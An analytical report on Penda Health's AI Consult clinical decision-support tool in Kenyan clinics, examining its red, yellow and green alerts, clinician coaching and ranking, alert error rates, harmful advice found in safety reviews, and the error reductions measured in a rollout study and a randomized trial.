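Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses. Most of Penda's clinicians became more responsive over the eleven weeks, so the alerts don't seem to have fatigued them. The least responsive clinicians became even less responsive, which could reflect either fatigue or disengagement. Eleven weeks is also a short test, since the decline in the earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite took 36 weeks.

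### Coaching, scores and ranks

Penda made the software faster and more reliable during the first month. On 1 March, it began what Korom and colleagues call "active deployment", a programme to persuade clinicians to use the advice.

Each clinic had peer champions, high-performing clinicians who showed colleagues how they used the tool and gave weekly coaching feedback. Branch managers explained its strengths and limits. In training sessions, Penda's clinical leaders presented real visits in which a clinician had received a red alert and acted on it.

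Penda also told each clinician with the tool their left-in-red rate and which tenth of the group they ranked in. Many were surprised by their rank. Managers publicly recognized clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

Penda introduced these measures close together, so the study can't show how much each one helped. Faster answers may have made the advice usable for the first time, or coaching may have persuaded clinicians to read alerts they had been closing. The ranks may have mattered most, since clinicians could see from them that someone was tracking their responses to alerts. Penda could have separated some of these effects by starting the coaching or the ranks at different times in different clinics.

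The comparison with shadow mode has a related weakness. Clinicians without the tool received neither alerts nor weekly feedback with personal scores and ranks based on the model's answers. That feedback alone might have improved clinicians' notes, so the difference between the groups is the combined effect of AI Consult and Penda's management of it.

Other clinics that install the same software could get results closer to those of Penda's first month, when clinicians left most red alerts unresolved.

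### Good care or agreement with the model

Clinicians score better on the left-in-red rate when a visit ends with an alert other than red. If the red alert was right, changing it usually requires better care, but clinicians can also change it in other ways.

| What the clinician does | Effect on care | Left in red? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice | Better | Probably not |
| Follows wrong advice | Worse, or no better | Probably not |
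| Records an examination without doing it | None | Probably not |
| Ignores correct advice | Misses an improvement | Yes |
| Rejects wrong advice | Avoids a mistake | Probably |
| Treats an emergency correctly | Good care | Possibly, at the first stage |

Penda had good reason to push clinicians to act on the advice more often. In their safety review of version 1, Agweyu and colleagues examined 1,469 visits and found that clinicians changed nothing in response to the model's advice in 62% of them. In 362 visits, clinicians continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model.

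But the same review found that clinicians acted on 58% of the model's harmful recommendations and only 22% of its beneficial ones. Taken at face value, this suggests that clinicians were bad at telling good advice from bad, and that pressure to comply could do harm.

Part of the difference may reflect clinicians' tendency to keep their original plan. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved an omission, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "follow" that advice by carrying on as planned, whereas beneficial advice usually required them to change something.

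More compliance would probably help more patients than it harmed. Based on the review's percentages, about 540 visits had beneficial advice and about 115 had harmful advice. If clinicians had followed 10 percentage points more of both, they would have reduced a risk in about 54 more visits and accepted harmful advice in about 12 more. These figures cover all advice from version 1, so the balance for red alerts in version 2 may differ.

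Ranking clinicians may encourage them to read the alerts, but it may also push them to accept an alert they have good reason to reject, to protect their score. Someone is always in the bottom tenth, even if everyone is practising well. The most responsive clinicians had a rejection rate of zero, which may be a warning sign, because clinicians should occasionally reject alerts from a model that is sometimes wrong.

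Chance can also affect the ranks. Clinicians with the tool had a median of 395 visits in the study, or about 35 a week. If a clinician's true left-in-red rate is 20%, the standard error of one week's score is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 35) ≈ 6.8 percentage points

The score would then usually fall between about 7% and 33%, a range wide enough to move the clinician several deciles without any change in practice. Scores covering a longer period would be more stable.

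The left-in-red rate was a sensible way to discover that clinicians were disregarding alerts, but it is a weaker basis for ranking individual clinicians. Penda could have a senior clinician review a sample of each clinician's rejected alerts and count justified rejections as good decisions. This would take more staff time, but it would no longer penalize clinicians for correctly rejecting an alert.

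Sarah Kiptinness, Penda's head of medical services, also described a plan to use the alert data to give clinicians feedback on specific subjects (Park, 2025, *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*). A clinician might learn, for example, that they manage obstetric cases well but need to study parts of paediatrics. This would be more useful than a rank because the clinician would know what to study.

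### About two interruptions an hour

The started-red rate gives a rough idea of how often the tool interrupts clinicians. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. If one clinician saw that many and 35% of visits started red, then:

0.35 × 5 = 1.75 and 0.35 × 6 = 2.1

That is about two visits with a forced interruption an hour, or 14 to 17 in an eight-hour shift. At the 45% rate from the start of the rollout, it would be 18 to 22 per shift.

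The number of pop-ups could be higher, because a visit can have more than one red alert, at the same stage or at different ones. It could be lower if Njeri's figure describes several clinicians working together. At the rollout's median of 16.4 minutes per patient, one clinician would see fewer than four patients an hour, and about 1.3 of those visits would have at least one red alert.

Two interruptions an hour is manageable if most are useful, but it is a lot for a tool that Penda designed to interrupt clinicians only for a material risk. Most patients at these clinics have common illnesses, yet more than a third of visits started with a red alert even after clinicians had improved.

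In the version 1 safety review, physicians found some safety concern in 37% of clinicians' initial notes, but a risk of severe or life-threatening harm in only 9%. If only that 9% had triggered a pop-up, a clinician seeing five or six patients an hour would get about one every two hours. The 9% figure probably overstates how often severe risks occur, because clinicians had chosen to request detailed advice on these visits, which may have been harder than average.

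In practice, red alerts cover much more than grave danger, which fits the broad definition of red in Penda's prompts. If most red alerts concern lesser problems, clinicians may respond less urgently to one about a child who needs oxygen.

### Time with patients

The two main studies disagree about whether AI Consult lengthens visits.

| Median time per patient | With the tool | Without the tool |
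|---|---|---|
| Rollout study, attending time | 16.4 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
| Randomized trial, consultation time | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The difference in time per patient in the rollout study is large. A clinician working without a break would see about 4.6 patients an hour at 13.0 minutes each and 3.7 at 16.4 minutes. At the slower pace, a busy clinic could have longer queues or need more staff. Korom and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between quality and time.

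Median consultation length in the trial was the same with and without the tool, but there was a small difference in the spread. The middle half of consultations lasted 7 to 17 minutes without the tool and 8 to 17 minutes with it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool added between zero and one minute, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). They planned this comparison only after the trial, so it deserves some caution, but it makes an increase of more than three minutes unlikely under the trial's conditions.

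Coaching may explain much of the disagreement. During the rollout, Penda asked clinicians to finish their notes with the patient present, wait for the model and deal with red alerts, all of which takes time. The trial added no incentives, so clinicians may have spent less time on the tool's advice.

Even the clinicians without the tool took two minutes longer in the rollout than in the trial, so the patients or the method of timing probably differed between the two studies.

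Patients in the trial didn't seem to mind the tool's effect on their visits. Of the 826 who completed a satisfaction survey, 95% said the consultation was the right length, and the answers were similar in both groups. The median satisfaction score was 4 out of 5 in each group. The survey could not measure any delay for people still in the waiting room.

### Clinicians' ratings and complaints

Clinicians could give each of the model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In the rollout study, they rated 19,493 of 155,450 answers (12.5%). Of those ratings, 18,424 (94.5%) were positive and 1,069 (5.5%) were negative. About 13% were negative in the first two weeks, while Penda was still revising the prompts, and 4% to 7% were negative in each later week.

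The ratings are encouraging, but clinicians rated only one in eight answers, and those who close alerts without reading them are unlikely to rate them. Some of the positive ratings may also be for green ticks that matched the clinician's own judgment. Ratings of red alerts alone would better show whether the interruptions were worthwhile.

Njeri told NPR that she found half of the recommendations unhelpful, but that even those were seldom wrong, Michigan Public reported. A high approval rate can therefore coexist with many unhelpful alerts. A clinician may give a thumbs-down to a wrong answer but not bother to rate one that is correct but useless. Too many such useless alerts can still cause fatigue.

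Penda also ran an anonymous survey at the end of the rollout, and 36 of the 57 clinicians with the tool replied. All 36 said it improved the quality of their care, and 75% said the improvement was substantial. Their satisfaction was more moderate, with 42% "very satisfied" and 58% "somewhat satisfied".

The tool's net promoter score was 78. This score is the percentage of people who would strongly recommend a product minus the percentage who would not. With 36 replies, a score of 78 means there were 28 more enthusiasts than critics. But the 21 clinicians who didn't reply may have included those who paid least attention to the alerts.

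In written comments, one clinician said the tool could "see the small things we overlook", and another said it "acts like a consultant in the room". Others mentioned alert fatigue or asked for fewer prompts. Clinicians also complained about shifting advice and about red alerts for justified injections.

One clinician asked Penda to stop the tool "exaggerating certain conditions that require simple management". Another wanted it to match Kenyan guidelines more closely and reported problems with its advice on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies. The second complaint is more worrying, because a clinician who distrusts the tool's advice on emergencies may reject it when a patient needs treatment quickly.

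### Learning, writing for the model and losing skill

Korom and colleagues interpret the fall in the started-red rate as evidence that clinicians learned from the alerts. A clinician who has been warned several times about unnecessary antibiotics may stop prescribing them, so the first check of the next patient's treatment is no longer red. The started-red rate for treatment alone fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Korom and colleagues calculate that clinicians avoided one important initial treatment error for every 7 to 10 patients.

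The rate stayed level among clinicians in shadow mode, who did not have the tool, which makes this interpretation more credible. If Penda had merely made the prompts more lenient, the rate should have fallen in both groups. Clinicians also described learning in the survey. One wrote that the tool "has made me be thoughtful on prescriptions" of medicines that clinicians often give unnecessarily.

An early alert about the notes may also lead the clinician to ask another question and so reach a better first diagnosis later in the visit, without learning anything lasting. Korom and colleagues therefore looked separately at the history stages, which come first, and found a similar fall there. Carry-over within the visit is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

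Clinicians may have learned how to use the software as well as how to practise better medicine. They can prevent a red alert by finishing a sentence before clicking elsewhere, or by adding a phrase the model usually flags as missing, without necessarily changing the patient's care. Counting each avoided red alert as an avoided treatment error also assumes that the model was right each time.

Note lengths suggest that clinicians adapted their writing. In the rollout's first weeks, the median note was about 500 characters with the tool and 400 without it. In the week of 10 March, soon after coaching began, it was 600 with the tool and 450 without. Clinicians may have written longer notes because they examined patients more carefully, or they may have described the same examination in more words.

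When language models graded the visits, their grades showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than physicians' grades did on most measures. Korom and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people try to improve their score on it. Clinicians had spent weeks writing notes for one OpenAI model, and other OpenAI models then graded those notes.

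The fall in red alerts about treatment is better evidence of learning than the fall in red alerts about history. A clinician can add "no neck stiffness" to a note without examining the patient, but removing metronidazole from a prescription changes what the patient receives. However, treatment alerts can also concern advice or follow-up plans, which a clinician can easily write down without carrying out.

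The study also did not set out to measure learning. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, told Park that clinicians' use of AI Consult as a learning tool was a surprise. The finding may be real, but confirming it would require a study designed to test it.

The opposite risk is that clinicians who expect the model to catch their mistakes may think less carefully and gradually lose skill. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern in the trial paper and cite an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies. Obong’o and colleagues heard in interviews about version 1 that the tool helped clinicians learn, but did not study dependence on it.

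The rollout provides some evidence against rapid deskilling. The share of clinicians' first entries that were red fell, but it should have risen if clinicians had started leaving the checking to the model. However, all of those entries came from clinicians who knew the tool was on. This started-red rate also covers only problems the model detects, so it could fall while clinicians became worse at recognizing the problems it misses.

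Dependence on AI Consult would matter most when the internet fails or a clinician moves to a clinic without the tool. Kiptinness told Park that many clinicians wanted to keep it because it gave them more confidence. Korom said Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without it. Both comments suggest that people value the tool, but they also make it more important to know how clinicians perform without it.

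Penda could test whether clinicians have learned something lasting by switching some experienced users to its existing shadow mode for a few weeks and comparing their started-red rates with those from before they had the tool. A rate that stayed low would suggest that they had. If it rose to the old level, the improvement had depended on the alerts, and if it rose higher, the clinicians may have lost skill. Physicians would also need to assess the patients' actual care, because clinicians could keep the habit of writing notes that the model rates well without giving better care.

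## How often the colours are right

A wrong red alert interrupts clinicians needlessly, and a wrong green tick marks faulty care as fine. Of the four studies of AI Consult, only the rollout study checked all three colours. Physicians who didn't know about the tool graded a random sample of visits, and Korom and colleagues compared the grades with the last colour the model returned at each stage.

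### Error rates by final colour

The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found a clinically meaningful error.

| Stage | Last answer red | Last answer yellow | Last answer green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Errors in history, diagnosis and treatment were more common in visits with yellow alerts than in those with green, and most common in those with red. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison includes clinicians in shadow mode, who never saw the colours and so couldn't have adapted their notes to them.

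The colours are a useful but imprecise guide to errors in treatment plans. Physicians found errors in about half of all plans, compared with 68% of those with a final red and 34% of those with a final green.

For investigations, the colour made no difference. One likely reason is that the physicians and the model used different criteria. The physicians scored each stage from 1 to 5, and only a 1 or 2 counted as an error. Ordering too many tests scored 3 at worst, so only missing a useful test could count as an error. Penda instructs the model to flag unnecessary tests too. A full blood count for a simple cold could therefore set off an alert in a visit the physicians considered error-free.

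There were also few red answers at this stage. The 95% confidence interval for their error rate is 19.9% to 41.1%, a width that implies only about 70 visits. With so few, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The same method suggests that about 1,700 graded visits had a colour for investigations, compared with about 2,900 for diagnosis. In many of the others, the clinician probably ordered no tests, so the check never ran.

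The physicians also judged diagnoses by a different standard from the prompt's. They could still give a visit a passing score of 3 if the clinician left out an important second diagnosis, such as high blood pressure. The prompt requires a red alert whenever a blood count shows anaemia that the clinician hasn't listed. Physicians found no error in 54% of the diagnoses marked red, but some of those alerts may therefore have been correct by Penda's own rules.

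The widths of the intervals also suggest that most of the errors remaining at the end of a visit came with only an optional yellow alert. About a quarter of the treatment errors were in plans that ended red, nearly two-thirds in those that ended yellow and about a tenth in those that ended green. For diagnosis errors, the shares were about 16% red, 55% yellow and 28% green.

These are final colours, so the count leaves out most errors that clinicians corrected after a red alert. Red alerts therefore caught more than a quarter of the original errors. Clinicians had also rightly rejected some of the remaining red alerts, so the error rate among all red alerts may have been higher than the table shows.

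### What a green tick is worth

In the rollout study, physicians found an error in one in three of the treatment plans given a green tick. A clinician could reasonably take that tick to mean that the plan is sound.

Not all of these errors were dangerous. A score of 2 could mean a minor dosage error or an antibiotic that was broader than necessary. A score of 1 could mean a serious overdose for a child's weight, but also any antibiotic given without a reason in the notes. Korom and colleagues don't separate the two scores by colour, so the share of green plans that put a patient at serious risk is unknown. The tool clearly should still have caught unnecessary antibiotics, since the treatment prompt includes an instruction to flag antibiotics for viral illnesses in red.

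People tend to accept the mistakes of an automated system that is usually right, a tendency researchers call automation bias. For example, a clinician who is unsure about a dose might check a guideline if the screen stays blank, but not if it shows a green tick. Korom and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians checked less after a green answer, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

A grey mark with the words "check finished" would still tell clinicians that no alert was coming, without appearing to approve the plan.

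The one-in-three figure is uncertain because two physicians grading the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. On the kappa scale, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was only fair, ranging from 0.22 to 0.29 across the four stages.

Random mistakes by graders make the colours look more alike than they are. Suppose that each physician missed 15% of the real treatment errors and wrongly found an error in 15% of the sound plans. If p is the true error rate, then:

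observed error rate = 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)

The true error rate would then be 27% for green, compared with the observed 33.6%, and 76% for red, compared with 68.1%. The 15% is invented, but more than a quarter of green plans would still contain an error if it were correct.

If the physicians graded too strictly, all the error rates would be too high, and a green tick would be safer than it appears here. But strict grading wouldn't explain why errors were more common under red. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a centre for diagnostic research at the University of California, San Francisco, called the study's baseline error rates unusually high and its way of measuring diagnostic errors non-standard. It warned that both might inflate the tool's reported benefit.

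### The trial's review of 1,000 red alerts

In the randomized trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice, recorded whether the clinician had followed it and judged whether that decision was justified. The table combines the first two results, using counts from the trial paper's flow diagram.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
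|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

The panel considered 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and did not follow the other 23.2%.

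Clinicians showed some ability to recognize bad advice. They rejected 17 of the 42 red alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 safe ones (22%). But they followed the other 25 at least in part, or about one in 40 of all red alerts. With only 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, these percentages are rough.

The panel judged the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4% of cases, although clinicians followed most of the advice at least partly. The breakdown explains this apparent conflict.

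| Clinician's response | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fully followed | 180 | 15 |
| Partly followed | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 18 | 214 |

In most of the unjustified decisions, clinicians had followed only part of the advice, and the panel evidently thought they should usually have followed the rest. The low figure therefore mainly reflects problems with how clinicians responded, not with the alerts.

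The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. It worked from the records, so a clinician who had a good reason for skipping a step but didn't write it down would have looked careless. The panel also seems to have relied heavily on its own rating of the advice, since clinicians fully followed 180 alerts that it rated safe, and it judged exactly 180 cases of full adherence justified. If it applied the same standard to rejected alerts, it would have marked a clinician wrong for dismissing advice that was safe but pointless.

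### Safe advice and true alarms

The 91.8% can include alerts that were not worth the interruption. Suppose a feverish child has a severe headache, and the clinician checks the child's neck for stiffness but forgets to write it down. A red alert then advises checking the neck. The advice is safe and appropriate, and a reviewer reading the notes would probably approve of it. But the clinician has already done the check, so only the notes need correcting.

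A red alert is a true alarm only if the problem exists and is serious enough to justify a pop-up. Agweyu and colleagues don't report whether the 1,000 alerts met either condition, so the trial gives no positive predictive value for red.

The rollout study comes closer to measuring real problems. Physicians found errors in 68% of the treatment plans and 46% of the diagnoses whose final colour was red. Both figures are well below 91.8%, but they can't replace the missing value either, because they cover only final colours and come from different visits.

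The panel also did not review a sample of yellow or green answers. Reviewing red alerts can uncover bad advice and unnecessary interruptions, but not problems the model did not flag. A model that returned red only for the most obvious errors would do very well in such a review while missing nearly all the others.

Outside researchers may soon be able to fill part of this gap by comparing error rates by colour, this time with grades from Kenyan family physicians. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes, the model's answers and colours, the patients' outcomes and the panel's ratings for 2,000 visits within a year of the trial's publication in June 2026.

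The trial's patient data offer some further reassurance about safety. Independent reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the tool. But a trial of this size can't rule out rare harm. When a harm occurs in none of n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 3/n. For the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had AI Consult, that is:

3 / 4,693 ≈ 0.064%, or about 1 in 1,600 patients

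A rate that high would mean about 250 serious events a year across Penda's roughly 400,000 annual visits. The true number could well be zero, and the trial's results are consistent with either figure.

### Harmful advice in version 1

Version 1 had no colours, so its safety review tested the model's advice more generally. Agweyu and colleagues published the review in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Penda selected 30 doctors from 162 applicants, and they assessed 1,469 visits in which a clinician had requested a comprehensive consultation.

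The doctors found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of the answers and potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). They rated 37 of those 115 a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines (54 answers), failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis (37) and wrong diagnoses (17).

Clinicians fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 visits and partly adopted it in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67 visits, or 4.6% of those reviewed. In one case, a clinician followed advice that led to an inappropriate antibiotic. In another, the clinician overrode an unsafe recommendation, made the correct diagnosis and referred the patient.

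Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice, and found no adverse outcomes caused by the advice. This is encouraging, but a patient who got worse and went to another clinic might not appear in those records.

In eight answers, the model contradicted the clinician's notes. For example, it reported no signs of dehydration in a patient whose notes didn't mention hydration. The same mistake could be more serious in version 2. If the model treats a missing examination as normal, it may return green when the examination should have set off a red alert.

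The reviewers also judged that 99% of the answers were at least mostly in line with local guidelines. Only 14 answers didn't meet that standard, so at least 101 of the 115 harmful ones did. An answer several paragraphs long can follow the guidelines in most respects and still recommend one wrong drug. Version 2 gives one reason and one action, so it has fewer chances to make such a mistake, and its prompts contain more local rules. The trial's 4.2% is lower than the review's 7.8%, but it covers only red alerts, so we can't use the two figures to measure how much safer version 2 is.

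### Why Penda's own audit found no unsafe advice

Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team had already audited version 1 by reviewing 100 randomly selected cases and scoring each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4, 14 a 3 and none a lower score. The remaining case had too little documentation to assess. The result helped persuade Penda's leaders to introduce the tool more widely.

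If 7.8% of answers were harmful, the chance of finding none among the 99 that the team scored would be:

(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. The two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards or looked at different kinds of answer, and the published methods suggest several ways they did.

Penda's team gave each answer a single overall score in the audit, while the 30 doctors in the safety review answered a separate question about whether it contained anything harmful. An answer with four good suggestions and one unsuitable medicine could score 4 in the audit and still count as harmful in the safety review.

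The doctors also treated omissions as harmful, and most of the major cases were omissions. Most examples of harm in Penda's scale were things the model might actively do, such as encouraging unnecessary tests or offering an inappropriate diagnosis, so Penda's team might have considered an answer that failed to correct the clinician neutral.

Some of the doctors may also have been unusually strict. One of the 30 raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and Agweyu and colleagues concluded that many of the major cases were judgement calls. Penda's team, however, was assessing its own organization's product and may have been lenient.

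The type of answer may have mattered too. The safety review covered only comprehensive consultations, the longest kind, while Penda's random sample probably included some shorter answers with fewer recommendations.

A narrower definition of harm removes most of the conflict.

| What counts as harmful | Rate in the safety review | Chance of none in 99 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Major and minor concerns | 7.8% | 0.03% |
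| Major concerns only | 2.5% | 8% |
| Major concerns, without the 10 from one doctor | 1.8% | 16% |

The audit is reasonable evidence that flagrantly dangerous advice was uncommon, but a sample of 99 could easily miss a problem that affects 1 or 2 answers in 100. The safety review is a better guide to how often an answer contained something a careful doctor would object to, because its sample was much larger and most of its reviewers had no stake in the result.

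### The 12 patient safety reports

Any member of Penda's staff can file a patient safety report when a patient is harmed or narrowly avoids harm. Staff filed 12 during the rollout study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients whose clinicians didn't have it. For those five, Penda could look up the alerts the model had produced in shadow mode.

| What the review found | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians with the tool |
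|---|---|---|
| The model flagged the problem | 3 | 3 |
| The model missed the problem | 0 | 3 |
| The notes lacked detail, or the patient left early | 2 | 1 |

The three problems flagged in shadow mode were anaemia that the clinician had not investigated, an unsafe prescription for a newborn and high-risk chest pain. The patient with chest pain, a young adult with a fast heart rate, died. The model had returned several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them.

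The other patient who died was the infant with low oxygen, whose clinician had the tool but may never have seen its red alerts. In both cases, the model flagged the danger, but the warning either could not reach the clinician or did not change the patient's care. Korom and colleagues considered both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the advice.

Alerts were so common that some would have preceded a bad outcome by coincidence. Nearly half of shadow-mode visits started red, so about four of the nine patients with adequate notes could be expected to have a red alert even if the colours were unrelated to outcomes. The six flagged cases are more convincing because Penda's reviewers matched the content of the alerts to what went wrong. An alert about oxygen for an infant with low oxygen is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the reviewers knew how each case had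 ended, which can make a warning look clearer than it was at the time.

The model missed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy, a positive test for *H. pylori* (a bacterium that can cause stomach ulcers), and a misdiagnosis involving a peptic ulcer in a child. Korom and colleagues don't report the colours shown in these visits, so the clinicians may have seen either green ticks or alerts about something else.

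Fixed rules could have helped with two of the three. A program can check a prescription against a list of drugs to avoid in pregnancy, if the clinician has recorded the pregnancy. It can also flag a positive test result that has no matching diagnosis or treatment. Running such rules alongside the language model would protect patients when the model misses something simple.

Korom and colleagues state that the tool's advice did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases. This is true in the sense that the advice created no new dangers, but it doesn't account for existing dangers that the tool failed to correct. Under the standard the 30 doctors used for version 1, some of the three missed problems might have counted as harmful answers.

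Twelve reports are also too few to estimate how often the tool misses serious problems. Penda's customer service team files many of them after hearing that a patient came to harm, so the reports may leave out patients who go to another hospital without telling Penda. The difference between seven reports among clinicians with the tool and five among those without it could easily be chance.

### Oversight of a tool that is usually right

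In the survey at the end of the rollout, one Penda clinician wrote that AI Consult was "not 100% detecting errors", and another that it "improves quality but also can mislead".

Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi who researches AI in healthcare and was not involved in the trial, worries that bad advice from new AI systems could lead to serious errors. Michigan Public reported that he told NPR that "even AI that's approved can still cause harm" and that oversight must therefore remain active. Kenya's device regulator has never assessed AI Consult, so his warning applies strongly to it.

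Oversight of AI Consult should include the green ticks, because clinicians are unlikely to complain about a problem the tool missed. Penda could have a doctor review about six green treatment plans a month from each of the 16 clinics, or nearly 100 in total. If a third of them contained an error, the estimated error rate would be accurate to within about 9 percentage points after one month and 3 points after a year. The doctor could also phone any patient whose treatment still needed correcting.

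## Effects on clinical errors and on patients

In the rollout study, physicians graded the records and found fewer errors among clinicians with AI Consult. In the randomized trial, researchers also followed the patients for two weeks and found no clear difference in how they fared.

### Errors in the rollout study

Korom and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,666 visits from the rollout's 39,579 visits to 106 clinicians (the paper's headline figure is 39,849). The sample was graded by 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who did not know about the tool. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

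The main results cover 1 March to 18 April 2025, after the first month of the rollout.

| Stage | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) | 11.3 |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) | 18.1 |
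| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) | 13.9 |

The error rates in the table are calculated from the two published figures beside them. Clinicians with the tool made about 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits than those without it, which is a large gain for software. But physicians still found an error in about half of the treatment plans from clinicians who had the tool.

The intervals were calculated as if every visit were independent. But visits to the same clinician tend to be similar, so 50 visits to one clinician provide less evidence about the tool than 50 visits to 50 clinicians. When Korom and colleagues adjusted for this, and for differences between clinics and patients, the reductions were 25.3% for history, 9.8% for investigations, 16.8% for diagnosis and 12.2% for treatment. The reduction for investigations was no longer statistically significant.

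Korom and colleagues also project that the tool would prevent about 22,000 diagnostic and 29,000 treatment errors a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. These figures are probably too high, because the 400,000 includes visits of every kind, even dental appointments and requests for over-the-counter medicines, and only about 60% of visits during the rollout were eligible for the study. Applying the same error reductions to 60% of annual visits gives about 13,000 diagnostic and 17,000 treatment errors prevented a year.

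### The first month and the visits with red alerts

The tool had less effect on most errors during the first month, before Penda began coaching clinicians to use it. The table gives the relative reductions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Stage | First month | Main period | Main period, visits with a red alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 16.7% (4.5% to 27.3%) | 31.8% | 30.8% (12.8% to 45.1%) |
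| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7% to 23.6%) | 10.3% | 17.9% (−72.6% to 60.9%) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% | 31.5% (14.0% to 45.5%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% | 18.0% (9.4% to 25.9%) |

The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. Korom and colleagues describe the effect in the main period as significantly greater and take this as evidence for coaching. Comparing the two published confidence intervals gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the evidence for treatment is a little weaker than they describe, and chance could account for the rise. Penda had also made the software faster by then. A real improvement is still the more likely explanation, because diagnosis and history-taking improved as well and the share of visits left in red fell over the same weeks.

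The tool seems to have helped most where it interrupted clinicians. In visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, clinicians with the tool made 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors, about twice the reduction across all visits. They were compared with clinicians without the tool in visits where the model returned red in shadow mode.

This comparison has a selection problem because the tool affects which visits produce red alerts. Random assignment made the two groups of clinicians similar, but it can't make their red-alert visits similar. For example, if clinicians learn from the alerts to stop prescribing antibiotics for colds, those visits no longer produce red alerts and drop out of the comparison, while the same kind of visit to a clinician without the tool stays in. The red alerts that remain for clinicians with the tool may concern harder cases, which would make the tool look less useful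 than it is.

The bias can also make the tool look more useful than it is. When a clinician changes an entry after an alert, the tool runs another check, which could produce a false red. Such false reds would add visits with sound care to the subset for clinicians with the tool. The larger reductions are consistent with red alerts preventing errors, but random assignment protects only the comparison across all visits from this bias.

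### Judging care from the notes

Two physicians independently graded 1,387 of the visits. Their scores were within one point of each other 67% of the time for treatment and 78% of the time for history.

Random disagreement of this kind tends to make the difference between the groups look smaller, as it does with the colours. If graders made mistakes 15% of the time, the invented rate used earlier for the colours, an observed fall from 57% to 49% would correspond to a true fall from about 59% to 49%, a relative fall of 17% instead of 13%.

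A more serious worry is that the physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A clinician who records every examination can get a better grade than one who gives the same care but writes less. Blinding can't remove this bias, because the tool changed the notes themselves.

Errors in history-taking fell the most, but this is also the stage where longer notes do most to improve ratings. The fall in treatment errors is more convincing because physicians found fewer wrong medicines, which longer notes alone can't easily explain. They also found fewer visits without proper patient education, though that can more easily improve in the notes without a change in care.

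The same worry applies more strongly to the grades from OpenAI's models, by which treatment errors fell 21.5% (GPT-4.1) and 19.1% (o3). The physicians' figure of 12.7% is safer to use.

Clinicians without the tool may also have picked up good habits from colleagues in the same clinic who used it, which would have made the two groups more alike and the effect look smaller. One clinician wrote in Penda's survey that the better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

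### What patients reported in the rollout

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit as part of its normal service. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The groups also hardly differed in how many patients saw a pharmacist, went to another clinic or made an unplanned return to Penda. More than 60% of patients had no follow-up data, and those who didn't answer may have fared differently.

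Such outcomes are hard to interpret. In these calls, 7.9% of patients whom the graders thought had received an inappropriate medicine had sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicines. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicines they feel they need. A tool that leads clinicians to withhold useless antibiotics could therefore send more patients to another clinic, even though their care has improved.

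### The randomized trial

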